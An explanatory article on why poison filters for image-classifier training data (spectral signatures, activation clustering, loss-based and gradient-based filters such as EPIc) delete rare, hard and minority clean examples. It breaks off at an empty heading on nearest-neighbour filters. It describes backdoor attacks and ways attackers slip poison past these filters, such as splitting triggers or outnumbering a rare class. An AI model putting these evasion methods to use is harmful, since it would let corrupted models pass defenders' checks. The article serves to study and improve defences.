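# How Poison Filters Remove Rare, Hard and Minority Examples from Training Data

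## What poison filters do and which clean examples they can remove

A poison filter scores the examples in a training set and removes those that look as if an attacker planted them, either before or while a machine-learning model trains on the data. These filters also remove clean examples, a loss called collateral removal. Unusual clean examples are most at risk, and some of them are the only examples from which a model could learn a rare label or learn about a small group of people.

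### Poisoning and backdoors

Image classifiers learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Most organisations scrape at least some of this data from the web, collect it from users or pay outsiders to label it. Anyone who can add to the collection can try to change how the trained model behaves, which is called data poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts these attacks by aim. Some raise the model's error rate on all inputs, some make it misclassify a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks change its behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

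The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. The researchers added copies of stop-sign pictures with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a user who tested it only on clean pictures would have had little reason to suspect it. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

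In that study the attacker ran the training. Poison filters are meant for cases where the defender trains the model but cannot vouch for the data, and there too an attacker needs to change very little. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 5,000 small training pictures for each of ten labels. One attack added pictures of planes labeled as birds, each with a single altered pixel as the trigger. With 250 poisoned pictures, the model labeled about 90% of test pictures carrying the trigger as birds, while its accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 92–93%, about the same as without the poison. Those 250 pictures amount to 5% of one class or 0.5% of the whole dataset. Papers report the poison share both ways, so readers should check which one a figure refers to.

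### The usual pipeline

In their survey, Cinà and colleagues divide defences into six families, including poison filters, which they call training data sanitization. Some of the other families change the training procedure or repair the finished model. Filters are appealing because they output a dataset, on which the defender can train any model by any method.

Most filters against backdoors work in roughly the way that Tran and colleagues laid out:

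1. Train a network on all of the suspect data, poison included. The network learns the backdoor.
2. Take the examples of each label in turn and use the trained network to compute an outlier score for each one, a number for how far it departs from the rest of its class.
3. Delete the examples with the highest scores.
4. Discard the network and train a new one from scratch on what remains.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the post-hoc workflow, because the defender lets the attack succeed once and then looks for its traces. Some filters skip the second training run and instead delete examples in several rounds during the first.

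The defender never learns which examples were poisoned, and has only the scores to decide how many high-scoring examples to delete. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks the class could contain. If an attacker planted 250 pictures and the defender guessed that number exactly, the filter would delete 375. At least 125 of those would be clean, even if the filter caught every poisoned one.

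### Counting hits and mistakes

Suppose a dataset holds 5,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 150 of the 5,100 for deletion. These numbers are invented.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deleted | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Kept | 10 | 4,940 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

Qi and colleagues define the true-positive rate as the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 60 of 5,000, or 1.2%. They describe the defender's problem as maximizing the true-positive rate while keeping the false-positive rate under a fixed limit.

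Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Unlike the other two measures, it depends heavily on how much poison the dataset contains. If the attacker had planted 10 examples instead of 100, a filter with the same two rates would have flagged 9 of them along with the same 60 clean ones, and its precision would have been 13%. In an unpoisoned dataset, every example a filter removes is clean.

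A filter with a low false-positive rate can also delete most or all of a small group, because the rate averages over all the clean data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 56 show a waterbird on land. A filter that deleted all 56 and no other clean picture would have a false-positive rate of about 1.2%, the same as in the table. Its group removal rate for waterbirds on land, the share of that group's training examples that it deletes, would be 100%.

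Attack success rate, one of two further measures that apply to the final model, is the share of the attacker's test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, Qi and colleagues add the trigger to test inputs from every class except the attacker's target and count how many the model assigns to the target. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, count only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. Success rates from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

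Worst-group accuracy is a model's test accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on clean data, with no attacker and no filter. On Waterbirds, the average test accuracy was 97.3% and the worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, where the network classified celebrity faces by hair colour, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Researchers still report both measures, for example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). The gap between average and worst-group accuracy matters here because the groups most likely to lose examples to a filter may be ones the model already classifies poorly.

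### Which clean data is at risk

A rare class is a label with far fewer training examples than the other labels. A traffic-sign dataset might have thousands of images of speed-limit signs and only forty of signs that warn of a level crossing. If a filter deleted thirty of those forty, the size of the dataset would barely change, but the model would have only ten images from which to learn the label.

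Minority subgroups are harder to notice because their labels may be common. CelebA has many pictures of blond people, but only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues define a group as a combination of a label and another attribute, such as hair colour and gender, and call it a minority when it is much smaller than the average group. The four groups in Waterbirds average about 1,200 pictures, and the smallest has 56. MultiNLI, a text dataset, contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that follows from the first and contains a word like "never". When the second attribute has not been recorded, often for reasons of privacy or cost, the defender cannot compute a group removal rate.

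Hard examples are clean examples that the model learns late or fits poorly, such as a stop sign half hidden by a branch at dusk. Many belong to no particular group, but examples from small groups tend to be hard. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early on the Waterbirds dataset, the network had fitted 86.2% of the training pictures overall but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. With full training, it fitted every training picture.

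Last, there are honest labelling mistakes, such as a woodland bird that an annotator labelled as a waterbird. The Waterbirds dataset has such errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes a test on a version with corrected labels. These mistakes look very much like the most common kind of backdoor poison, which is also a picture of one thing labelled as another. Only the poisoned picture contains a trigger, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

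The false-positive rate counts all of these deletions equally, but their effects on the model are very different. Removing a mislabelled bird may well improve the model, because it no longer trains on the wrong label. The effect of removing a hard example depends on what remains in the dataset. If there are many other examples of stop signs in poor light, losing one hardly matters.

The 56 waterbirds on land have no such replacements. Most waterbirds in the training set appear against water, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Within the waterbird label, that shortcut fails only on those 56 pictures. Without them, the model has no waterbirds on land to learn from, yet its average accuracy may barely drop because the large groups dominate it. Filtering can harm a rare class in the same way, but in that case the defender can at least count how many examples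 of each label remain.

### Why filters confuse unusual data with poison

The case for filtering, as Cinà and colleagues state it, is that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to affect training, so they will tend to show up as outliers. This seems right, but a filter has to make the reverse inference, that an example is poisoned because it is unusual. That inference is safe only if clean data is rarely unusual, or if the unusual clean examples do not matter.

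Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, make this second condition explicit. One of the filters they analyse keeps an example x with label y only if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y, where μ_y is the mean of all examples with that label and r_y is a radius that the defender chooses. They prove limits on how much harm any attacker can do to a model trained on the remaining data, assuming that the dataset is large enough for training error to predict test error and that outliers in the clean data do not strongly affect the model. One example they give is a radius that removes 30% of the data.

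The assumption is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which was to bound overall test error on two-class problems. Losing a few unusual examples at the edge of each class may well have little effect on overall error. The assumption is much worse if the goal is worst-group accuracy. If most waterbirds in a dataset are on water, the mean waterbird picture is largely water, and a waterbird on land can lie far from that mean solely because of its background.

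A better score can't avoid the problem without some further assumption. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature unless the defender knows something about the structure of the data. For example, attackers have used sunglasses as a trigger against face-recognition systems, but plenty of people also wear sunglasses in ordinary photographs. A cluster of such photographs under one name could be an attack, or it could show someone who often wears sunglasses. Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about what distinguishes poison, and which clean examples it removes depends on which ones fit that assumption.

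Most existing filters identify suspected poison in one of two ways. Some use representations, the vectors of activations that an inner layer of the network produces for its inputs, and flag examples whose vectors stand apart from others with the same label. These include the spectral method of Tran and colleagues and methods based on clustering. Other filters use measures of learning difficulty, such as how badly the model fits an example or how strongly that example affects the model's parameters. Most of these treat difficulty as a sign of poisoning, though a few flag examples that the model learns suspiciously easily.

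Neither signal shows who added an example to the dataset, so a filter can mistake clean examples for poisoned ones and keep the poison. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested filters against attacks aimed at one slice of the data. In one of their experiments, TRIM, a filter that repeatedly removes the examples with the highest loss, identified the real data as the attack and left the poison in. The resulting model was worse than it would have been without filtering.

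## Why spectral scores and activation clusters flag rare clean data

Spectral filters and activation clustering both examine a network's representations one class at a time. A spectral filter scores each example by its distance from the class average along a single direction. Activation clustering splits the class into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspect. Both methods assume that a poisoned class contains two populations, a large clean one and a small poisoned one. But a clean class can also contain two populations, such as a common kind of warning sign and a rare kind, and both methods then flag the rare kind as they would poison.

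### The spectral algorithm

After the first training run, Tran and colleagues record the representation of every training example at one of the network's later layers. Their algorithm then handles each label separately:

1. Average the representations of all examples with that label, and subtract this average from each of them.
2. Find the top singular vector v of the centred representations, which is the direction along which they are most spread out.
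3. Give each example the outlier score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is its representation and R̄ is the class average. This is the squared distance from the average, measured along v only.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, using the 1.5-times removal budget described earlier.

The score uses only the direction v, so the method depends on v pointing from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues found that this did not work on raw pixels, where the signal was too weak. They argue that it works on representations because a trigger predicts the attacker's label very reliably, so training pushes the network to amplify the trigger's signal. By the later layers, the poisoned examples lie well apart from the clean ones. In 33 of the 36 attack settings they list for CIFAR-10, one round of deletion left ten or fewer poisoned pictures.

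They also prove a condition under which the method must succeed. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which has to be below one half. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean representations of the clean and the poisoned examples, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then the condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

When the condition holds, some cutoff on the distance along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples within it. If σ is 1 and ε is 5%, the two means have to be about 11 units apart. Halving the amount of poison doubles the squared distance required. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, so the filter can also work on data that doesn't meet it.

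For rare clean data, the important term is σ², which must be at least as large as the variance of the clean examples in the direction where they vary most, even if only a few examples cause that variation. When a clean class forms one compact group, σ² is small and the condition is easy to meet. But if 2% of the clean examples are far from the rest, that distance adds to the clean variance, and σ² can become very large.

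### Why a clean minority looks like a poisoned one

The proof relies on a standard formula for the covariance of a mixture, which records how spread out the data is in each direction:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ = μ_D − μ_W.

The first two terms are the spread within the clean examples and within the poisoned ones. The third comes from the gap between the two groups' means and adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line joining those means. If this term is large enough, v points nearly along that line, and the poisoned examples get high scores.

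The formula applies to any second group, whether poisoned or clean. A group that makes up a share π of the class, and whose mean lies at an offset δ from the mean of the rest, adds π(1 − π)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ. If a class contains both poison and a clean minority, and they lie in different directions, v will mostly follow whichever adds more variance. Because the distance is squared, a smaller group can add more by lying somewhat farther out. A clean group that makes up 2% of the class adds more variance than poison that makes up 5% if it is about 1.6 times as far away.

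If π is now the minority's share of the clean examples, the minority raises σ² to at least the same product, π(1 − π)‖δ‖². The guarantee's condition can then hold only if ε‖Δ‖² is at least six times that amount, so the guarantee can be lost even when the poison contributes slightly more variance than the minority does.

Small groups also get the most extreme scores once v points towards them. Leaving noise aside, a minority with share π lies (1 − π)‖δ‖ from the class average, while everything else lies π‖δ‖ from it, so the minority's squared scores are ((1 − π)/π)² times as large. This ratio is 16 for a group that makes up 20% of the class and 2,401 for one that makes up 2%. The direction v aligns more easily with larger groups, but a filter with a fixed removal budget can delete a small group completely.

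Khaddaj and colleagues ran an experiment in which the two kinds of group coincide. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A network trained on the result tended to label other animals as cats when they wore hats. Ordinary photographs of cats in hats would form the same kind of group, as with the sunglasses mentioned earlier.

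### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical class has 10,000 examples in three groups, and the representations in each group have a variance of 1 in every direction around the group's mean. The first group is 9,300 ordinary clean examples centred on the origin. The second is 500 poisoned examples (5%) centred 11 units from the origin. The third is a clean subgroup of 200 examples (2%) centred 25 units from the origin in a perpendicular direction. The filter deletes the 750 examples with the highest scores, which is 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples.

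The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 11² ≈ 5.75 to the variance along its direction, and the subgroup adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 25² = 12.25 along its own. The top singular vector therefore points almost exactly at the subgroup, with a tilt of about 2.4 degrees. Measured along it, the subgroup lies about 24.5 units from the class average. The poisoned examples are centred only about 0.9 units from the average, and the ordinary ones about 0.5. Assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected deletions are:

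| | In the class | Deleted | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean examples | 9,300 | 492 | 5% |
| Clean subgroup | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Poisoned examples | 500 | 58 | 12% |
| Total | 10,000 | 750 | 7.5% |

Deleting 750 examples at random would have caught about 38 poisoned ones, so the filter does only slightly better than chance. It also removes every member of the subgroup. The defender can't see any of this from the scores alone, because 200 examples score far above everything else, just as they would in a successful detection.

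If we replace the 200 subgroup examples with ordinary ones, the top singular vector points at the poison, and the filter deletes essentially all 500 poisoned examples along with about 250 ordinary clean ones. The poison's squared distance is 121, just above the 120 that the separation condition requires without the subgroup but far below the roughly 1,670 it requires with the subgroup.

The outcome depends on the subgroup's offset of 25, which was chosen to demonstrate the effect. If the subgroup were less than about 17 units away, the poison would contribute more variance than the subgroup, and the filter would catch the poison. Finding out how often real subgroups lie far enough out requires examining the representations of trained networks.

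### How spectral scores behave on real data

Clean classes have substantial spread of their own. Tran and colleagues report the top singular value of the centred representations, which measures the spread along v, with and without poison. For CIFAR-10 birds, it rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when they added poisoned planes. For cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884 when they added poisoned cars. The increase was clear in both cases, but the clean value for birds was already about three quarters of the poisoned one.

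With less poison, or with an attack that spreads it out, v may not point toward the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the spectral filter in *SPECTRE*, using CIFAR-10 and a single-pixel trigger and varying the number of poisoned pictures. The filter removed the backdoor completely when there were at least 512. Between 64 and 256 it failed, and the retrained model followed the trigger more often than a model trained with no filter, because the filter had deleted clean pictures and kept the poison. The clean representations varied much more in some directions than in others, and the poison often separated from them along a direction with little variance. Hayase and colleagues found that this made the filter fail under most of the attacks they tried.

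An attacker can cause this failure deliberately by splitting the poisoned pictures among several triggers, each with its own direction. When Hayase and colleagues used two different pixels as triggers, with poison equal to 10% of the clean pictures in the class, most of the poison escaped the filter and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time.

These results confirm the part of the argument about v. They are weaker evidence about subgroups, because the clean variation along v need not come from a small, distinct group. It could be gradual, such as differences in lighting or in how much of the frame the animal fills. The filter would then still delete clean examples, but from both ends of that range, without removing a whole group.

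*SPECTRE* estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with methods that tolerate a share of outliers, then rescales the representations so that clean data has equal variance in every direction. Poison hidden in a low-variance direction then stands out. This clearly improved detection in the paper's tests, but it may not protect a rare clean group, because the estimator's guarantee assumes that clean data follows a single bell-shaped distribution. An estimator that discounts a few percent of outliers could discount a distant clean minority along with the poison, and the rescaling would then amplify both. Hayase and colleagues warn that directions in which clean data has heavy tails can mislead the estimate.

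Results also differ between datasets. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) benchmarks defences when several attackers poison the same training set. A spectral filter that deletes the top-scoring 15% of each class was the best existing defence on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

Tran and colleagues tested whether variety within a class could be a problem. They merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into one class called "pets" and added pictures of cars with a trigger and the label "pets". The filter removed every poisoned picture in all eight versions of this attack. The attack success rate fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 94%. They also added pictures of pets labelled as cars, and at most six poisoned pictures survived in any run.

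The test shows that a large natural division inside a class does not necessarily hide the poison. An equal split is the hardest case because it adds a quarter of the squared distance between the halves to the variance, more than an unequal split at the same distance would add. If the network had kept cats and dogs far apart, v would have aligned with the difference between them and missed the cars.

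The "pets" experiment does not test what happens to a small minority. The class is half cats and half dogs, so its average lies midway between them. Cats and dogs would therefore get similar scores even if v pointed from one to the other, and the filter would not delete mostly cats or mostly dogs. A fair test would keep all 5,000 dogs and perhaps 100 cats, then count the cats that survived. The results include the number of poisoned pictures left and the overall accuracies, but no separate counts for cats and dogs.

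### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) group the training examples by label. They use independent component analysis to reduce each example's activations in the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in thousands of dimensions. Then they split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

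Activation clustering is based on the idea that the network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean image "speed limit" because the image has the features of a speed-limit sign, but it gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. This difference should appear in the activations, and Chen and colleagues found that k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones.

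However, k-means with two centres returns two clusters for every class, including classes with no poison in them. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three. One of them retrains the model without the suspect cluster and checks how it classifies the missing examples, and this worked best in their tests. The other two are cheaper:

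- The relative-size rule flags a cluster if it contains a smaller share of the class than the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned.
- The silhouette rule uses a score that is high when examples lie close to their own cluster and far from the other. If the score for a class is above a threshold of about 0.10 to 0.15, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison.

Both of these rules can flag a rare clean group, for much the same reason as the spectral score. K-means looks for the division that leaves the least variance inside the clusters, which is also the one with the largest π(1 − π)‖δ‖², where π is now the share of examples in one cluster and δ is the offset between the two cluster averages. In the worked example above, this value is 12.25 for separating the clean subgroup from everything else and 5.75 for separating the poison. The best division would therefore isolate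 the 200 subgroup examples, and the size rule would delete all of them and none of the poison. Rescaling the directions to equal variance, as independent component analysis usually does, narrows the gap between the two values without changing which is larger.

The formula also implies some protection for very small groups. With unit noise in every direction, a group making up 2% of the class has to lie roughly seven units away before isolating it gives a better clustering than splitting the class through the middle. A closer group ends up inside one of two large clusters, neither of which is small enough to look suspicious.

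### What the clustering experiments found

Chen and colleagues again used merged classes to test whether natural variety would mislead the method. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they combined the sevens, eights and nines into one class and added either poisoned sixes or a poisoned mixture of fours, fives and sixes. They also added altered stop signs and speed-limit signs to the warning-sign class in LISA, a dataset of US traffic signs. That class already contained signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips, traffic lights and many other things. In every case, the method separated poisoned from clean examples with at least 99.9% accuracy.

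The result for warning signs is the paper's best evidence against the worry about subgroups, because real types of sign differ in frequency in a way that merged digits do not. But poisoned pictures made up a large share of that class, 30%, in the experiments for which Chen and colleagues report cluster sizes. The term π(1 − π) is 0.21 for a group of that size and about 0.02 for a group of 2%, so a rare type of sign would have had to lie more than three times as far away as the poison for the best division to separate it instead. These runs also used the retraining check to decide which cluster was poisoned, so they did not test the two rules that need no retraining.

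The results on classes without poison give less support to those rules. In eight of the ten clean classes, the smaller cluster held at least 37% of the examples. The other two, the digit four and the merged class of sevens, eights and nines, split 30/70. A defender who assumed that poison could make up as much as 35% of a class would have deleted the smaller cluster in both, losing about 30% of each class's clean examples.

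The silhouette scores also overlapped, with clean classes scoring between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.10 would flag three of the ten clean classes, and a threshold of 0.15 would miss three of the ten poisoned ones. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 with and without poison, so no threshold could have distinguished the two versions. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a trusted clean dataset, but many defenders will not have one.

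Activation clustering raised a much clearer false alarm on a more varied dataset. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), researchers ran the method's released code on a detector that classifies Android apps as benign or malicious. The code flags a class if either cluster contains less than 35% of it. The malware class held 400 families, 13 of which supplied 80% of the samples. The researchers never poisoned this class, but in each of three models trained on clean data, the method split it into clusters of 4% and 96%, with silhouette scores between 0.34 and 0.36. These scores are higher than those of any class that Chen and colleagues had poisoned. Both rules would therefore have flagged the class as poisoned, and a defender who acted on them would have deleted 4% of the malware samples. The results do not show which families those samples came from, but the researchers suspect that the diversity within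 each class violates the method's assumption that clean samples are hard to separate.

The benign class raised false alarms too. In two of the three clean models, its smaller cluster fell below 35%, at 31% and 32%. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, also found false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data, but only in some training runs.

Chen and colleagues suggest that merged classes did not confuse their method because a network only has to learn differences between examples it must label differently. It has to distinguish the source of the poison from the target class, but not sevens from eights if both have the same label. Their plots support this, since the activations of the sevens, eights and nines overlapped, while the poisoned digits lay near the class they came from. The same reasoning probably explains why the merged cats and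 dogs caused so little trouble for the spectral filter.

This explanation covers variation that the network does not need for classification. It applies much less well to the waterbirds on land described earlier, because the network can use the land or water background as a shortcut to the label. A waterbird on land has the label of one class and the background of the other, so its representation may well lie towards the landbirds. Similarly, a poisoned picture has the target label but most of the features of its source class. The merged classes in these tests contain no clean minority that resembles another class, so the tests do not cover that case.

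Defences still rely on the smaller cluster. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a method for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In each class, it takes the smaller of two clusters and adds the examples that a spectral filter flags. It uses this suspect set to train another model that helps remove the backdoor, rather than simply deleting the examples. But a clean example is treated as suspect if either the clustering or the spectral filter flags it.

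### When poison outnumbers a rare class

Poison may not be a minority of a rare class, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is. A fixed number of poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the dataset but most of a small class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a separate poisoning ratio for each class.

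Tamang gives the poisoned share of the target class as p/(q + p), where q is the class's clean examples as a share of the original dataset, and p is the added poison, all with the target label, as a share of the same dataset. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 examples has 250 in a rare class (q = 0.5%), and an attacker adds 500 poisoned examples with that label (p = 1%). Two thirds of the 750 examples in the class are now poison. If k-means separates the two groups correctly, the smaller cluster consists of the 250 clean examples. They make up 33% of the class, which is below the 35% limit in the released code, so the filter deletes all of them and keeps all the poison.

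The next table repeats the calculation for other class sizes, keeping p at 1% and assuming that k-means separates poison from clean data perfectly.

| Clean examples of the class, as a share of the dataset | Poisoned share of the class | What the 35% size rule deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | The poison |
| 2% | 33% | The poison |
| 1% | 50% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 67% | All clean examples of the class |
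| 0.1% | 91% | All clean examples of the class |

With this limit, the reversal begins when the clean examples number fewer than about 54% of the poisoned ones. The attacker chooses which label to target, and in a class with 40 clean pictures, 75 poisoned ones are enough. The retrained model would then learn that label from poisoned pictures alone. A better clustering method does not help, because the error comes from the rule that chooses between the clusters. Chen and colleagues state that this rule assumes the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data. That assumption is much harder to accept for every label than for the dataset as a whole.

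Spectral scores also reverse when two thirds of the class is poison. The class average is then twice as far from the clean examples as from the poison, measured along the line between the two groups. The clean examples' squared scores are therefore about four times as high, and the filter deletes them first. With the usual budget of 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples, it would delete all 750 examples in the class.

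The reversal is a deduction from how the two methods work. Poison made up at most 33% of a class in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and 50% in Tamang's, so neither tested a class that was mostly poison. Tamang's results at 50% fit the argument. He relabelled 5,000 triggered pictures in CIFAR-10 so that half of the target class was poison, and the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test pictures. Activation clustering with a 35% limit flagged nothing in five training runs, as predicted in the table. The spectral score did barely better than chance, ranking a random poisoned picture above a random clean one 54.5% of the time.

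Tamang tentatively attributes the first failure to the size limit and does not explain the second. The variance argument may explain it. When poison makes up exactly half of a class, the average lies midway between the two groups, so the squared distance from it is the same for both.

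## Filters based on learning difficulty, and the limits of telling hard data from poison

Spectral filters and activation clustering look for a separate group inside a class. Other filters score each example by how hard it is to learn, based on the network's loss on the example, the direction in which the example pushes the network's parameters, or whether its nearest neighbours have the same label. Poison often scores high on these measures, but so do mislabelled pictures and pictures from small groups, because most of the data that resembles them has a different label.

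### High-loss filters

The simplest measure of difficulty is the training loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. The loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 2.3 when p is 0.10. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the usual filter, which trains a model on all the data, computes its loss on every example, and discards a fixed share of each class, such as the 5% with the highest loss.

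Small groups can have much higher losses than large ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured average losses on unpoisoned CelebA data of 0.07 for non-blond men, 0.16 for non-blond women, 0.79 for blond women and 1.90 for blond men. Blond men make up about 6% of the pictures labelled blond, so in the worst case a filter that discards 5% of that class could delete most of the blond men and no blond women. The two groups' losses probably overlap, so the real split would be less extreme.

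Honest labelling mistakes also tend to have high losses, but a high-loss filter only catches the ones on easy pictures. With two labels, a model that assigns an easy picture's correct label a probability of 0.95 assigns the wrong label 0.05, so the picture would have a high loss if an annotator had mislabelled it. For a hard picture, such as a waterbird on land, the model might assign the correct label only 0.30 and the wrong one 0.70. The filter could then delete the waterbirds on land that annotators labelled correctly and keep the ones they mistook for landbirds.

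Poison also doesn't need to have a high loss. Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with poison that gets past a filter for high-loss examples. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters, which fit the training data well but make many errors on test data, and then computes poisoned examples that lead training to those parameters. The poison fits the decoy parameters, so it has a low loss in the finished model. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, even when the defender used filters.

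### EPIc and isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, designed a filter called EPIc mainly for attacks that people can't see. In the main attack they tested, the attacker tries to make the network misclassify one particular test picture by altering 1% of the training pictures. Each pixel in those pictures changes by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the labels stay correct.

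The gradient of an example's loss determines how that example changes the network's parameters during training. The attacker chooses the alterations so that training on the poisoned pictures changes the parameters in the same way as training on the chosen test picture with the attacker's label would. This is difficult with such small alterations. When Yang and colleagues trained networks from scratch, only about 40 of the 500 poisoned pictures (8%) were responsible for the attack's success. During training, the gradients of these pictures moved away from those of the rest of their class. They also differed from each other, because each picture had started from a different original.

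EPIc deletes examples whose gradients are isolated in this way:

1. Train the network on all of the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the dataset).
2. For each class, compute every example's gradient at the network's last layer.
3. Select some examples as medoids, or representatives, so that the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid is as small as possible. A greedy algorithm picks them one at a time, up to 10–30% of the data.
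4. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and delete every medoid that represents only itself.
5. Train for a few more epochs and return to step 2.

Across 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIc reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 1%. Yang and colleagues also tried deleting the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, but this removed more clean data and still missed much of the effective poison. So on a dataset with ten labels, isolation is a better sign of this kind of poison than loss.

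However, clean examples can be isolated too. For a network with a linear last layer and cross-entropy loss, the gradient that EPIc uses is Wᵀ(p − y), where W is the last layer's weight matrix, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is a vector with a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. When the network fits an example well, p is close to y, so the gradient is close to zero. The gradients of well-fitted examples therefore lie close together, even when the images look very different. The gradients of badly fitted examples, including hard, mislabelled and minority ones, are spread out.

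This is worse for examples that the network learns late, because EPIc checks for isolated examples every 10 epochs in a 200-epoch run and never restores what it deletes. A clean example that the network would have fitted by epoch 100 may be isolated at epoch 20 and deleted.

With two labels, EPIc can use only the loss. Suppose the network gives a picture labelled "waterbird" a probability q of being a landbird. The picture's gradient is then q times a vector that is the same for every picture labelled "waterbird". The distance between two such gradients therefore depends only on the difference in q, and q determines the loss. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc on Waterbirds and CelebA, which both have two labels, so the advantage over loss that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to those benchmarks.

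In an invented example, a class has 1,000 examples, and q is below 0.01 for 980 of them. The other 20 have q values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1. EPIc selects 100 medoids. Leaving out any of the 20 hard examples would add at least 0.04 to the total distance. After the first dozen or so medoids among the easy examples, each further one reduces the distance by much less. The algorithm therefore makes all 20 hard examples medoids. Each represents only itself, so EPIc deletes all of them.

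If the 20 had almost the same q, a few medoids could represent them all, and most would survive. A minority whose members are hard for the same reason might therefore be safer than a scattered one. But in tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, EPIc removed examples from the smallest groups at about the same rate as the poison.

EPIc also puts rare classes at risk because its published pseudocode selects the same number of medoids in every class. This makes no difference on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. But in a dataset of 40,000 traffic sign pictures with 40 labels, selecting 10% of the data would mean 100 medoids per class. If a rare sign had only 40 pictures, all of them would become medoids, and EPIc would delete every picture that had no exact duplicate. Scaling the number of medoids with the size of the class would avoid this.

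Yang and colleagues also prove that training with EPIc reduces the loss almost as well as training on the full dataset, provided the deletions change the overall gradient only slightly. The guarantee covers only total loss, so it can hold even if the model misclassifies every example in a small group.

### Nearest-neighbour filters

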